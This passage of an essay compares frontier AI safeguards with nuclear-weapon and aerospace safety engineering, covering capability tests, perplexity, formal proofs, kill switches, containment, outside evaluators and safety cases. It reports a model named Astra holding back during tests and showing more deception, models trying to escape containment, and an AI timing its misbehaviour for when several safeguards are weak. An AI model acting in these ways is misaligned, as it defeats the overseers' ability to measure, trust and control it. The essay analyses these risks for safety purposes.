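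Frequent tests help only if they reveal what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies include conditions for halting development and tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities. But *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a warning that no small team can discover everything millions of internet users will get a model to do after its release. A model may also hold back during tests, as Astra did when testers asked it to. Test results therefore establish a minimum for the model's abilities, not the maximum needed to set a safety margin.

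On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. By then the model was already running inside the company. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use without waiting for proof. Acting when a threshold might have been crossed is probably the closest thing developers have to a safety margin, although in this case OpenAI acted too late to protect most of the model's development.

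On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building systems beyond each limit, and the first test would be whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it, then over $N$ pieces:

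$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

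A bigger problem is that nobody knows at what perplexity, or at what score on any other test, a critical try would become possible. That depends partly on how well the rest of the world can defend itself and on what other AI systems would do. Developers may be able to measure how far a model is from a particular skill, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, but they cannot measure how far it is from being able to take control.

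### Formal proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to provide safety guarantees, to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks a proof that the AI will have only acceptable effects.

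Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. Its effects are acceptable if the water never rises above the top of the dam, and the model of the world describes how rain and open gates change the water level. A proof could then cover every possible sequence of rainfall within stated limits, which no amount of testing could. But the proof would not rule out a landslide pushing a wave over the dam, because the model leaves out landslides. Los Alamos made this kind of mistake when it left lithium-7 out of its predictions for Castle Bravo.

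The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a general-purpose system would require a far more complete model of the world. An AI assistant affects the world mostly through people who read its answers, and nobody has equations for what those people will do. Stating "causes no serious harm" in mathematics is just as hard. Supporters can reply that society should get more of AI's benefits from narrow systems that engineers can verify. That would be safer, but companies are mostly building general systems, and no developer has produced a safety guarantee of this kind for a frontier model. For now, proofs seem more promising for the simple equipment around a model, such as a device that blocks network traffic, than for the model itself.

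Researchers have since obtained weaker guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which weaker AI systems oversee a stronger agent, and the level of caution depends on the number of violations so far. With a target violation rate of 10%, the agent broke the rules 9.7% of the time in software tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. The mathematics guarantees limits on violation rates without assuming that future tasks will resemble past ones. But the basic guarantee requires feedback after each step on whether a violation occurred, so the method is a fast, automated form of learning from failure. According to the paper, it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

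### A weak link for AI

A nuclear weapon's weak link works because it is essential for a detonation, fails early in any fire and needs nobody to operate it. An AI counterpart would have to be something a model needs, and it would have to stop working before the other safeguards do. The most obvious candidate is access to computers, because a model cannot run without them.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, uses this dependence. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job is still allowed to run. An order to stop a job cuts off the model's output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. This is an improvement on a system that has to keep working to be safe, and it does not rely on each experiment's code, which researchers often change.

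Control Room still falls short of a weak link. Unless the system breaks down, a person or a monitoring program has to detect the problem and decide to act before the 35 seconds begin. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. Control Room also cannot stop a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers or undo what an agent has already done.

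A closer counterpart would have to work wherever the model ran. For example, chips could be built to run a powerful model only if they regularly received fresh permission, so that a stolen copy would stop working. The mechanism would have to be simple enough for engineers to analyse completely and hard for the model to change, and nearly all chips able to run the model would need it. A weapon cannot change the temperature at which one of its parts melts, but any permission system includes software, people or both, and a capable AI might be able to influence them.

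OpenAI has also copied the principle of isolation by cutting its training clusters off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, which is a sensible test as long as the models use their full abilities.

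### What outside evaluators can see

Sandia's reviewers had their own budget and could question anything about a weapon. OpenAI's decisions may go to an internal safety group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. These reviewers are closer to the work than outsiders, but they belong to the organisation that benefits from a favourable decision.

Outsiders have more access than they did when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who get access similar to an employee's. Before anyone outside the company used a model, evaluators with this access, or the access OpenAI agreed to in November, could check whether training had rewarded bad behaviour or whether a monitor had become less effective.

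Both arrangements are voluntary, though Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it harder for a developer to choose its own tests, but a body formed by the companies would face the same doubts about independence that the Drell panel raised about military reviewers. Someone would also need the power to stop the work if the evaluators were not convinced.

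### Whether careful engineers would refuse

The most basic objection to using these methods for AI is that they rely on knowledge that nobody has yet. Sandia could base its weak links on melting points, but no comparable theory predicts how a model will behave in a new situation. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures by a long-running model that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from them and then restored limited use. The response was a good example of learning from failure, but the failures showed that the earlier tests were incomplete. Control arguments need less theory because they assume the worst about a model's aims, but they still depend on a reliable limit on its abilities, which is hard to establish.

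An AI may also look for ways around its safeguards, which a fire or a faulty valve cannot do. If it chooses when to misbehave, it can wait until several safeguards are weak at once, so multiplying their average failure rates will underestimate the risk. Computer security engineers already design against intelligent attackers, so their experience is more relevant here than NASA's data on valves. But they usually improve their defences after attacks, and a critical try would leave no opportunity to do that.

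Yudkowsky concludes that careful engineers would decline to build superintelligence until they understood it far better. That seems to be what Sandia or NASA would do with a device they understood so poorly and had to keep under control. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though not zero, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it. Competition may explain why a company continues, but it is not evidence that the company's safeguards will work.

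Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that relying on safety cases could make matters worse. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors would approve confusing arguments, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He compares waiting for a safety case to fail with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. He would rather have the government slow AI development now, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

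His warning about weak cases is convincing, but it applies mainly to using them as grounds for approval. Methods too weak to establish that a system is safe can still expose flaws in the argument that it is. A reviewer does not need a theory of AI to see that one agent could disable two safeguards the case treats as independent, or that the case relies on a monitor nobody has tested on the latest model. If the developer has to prove safety, either gap is a reason to stop.

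OpenAI has already held back some work for such reasons. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because tests had found more deception than in the previous model. These decisions show that a company can refuse to go ahead because evidence is incomplete, but they were not a very hard test of OpenAI's resolve. Altman described withholding GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Refusing to release a model would be harder if customers wanted it, it had passed every test, and the only objection was that the tests could not show it was safe.
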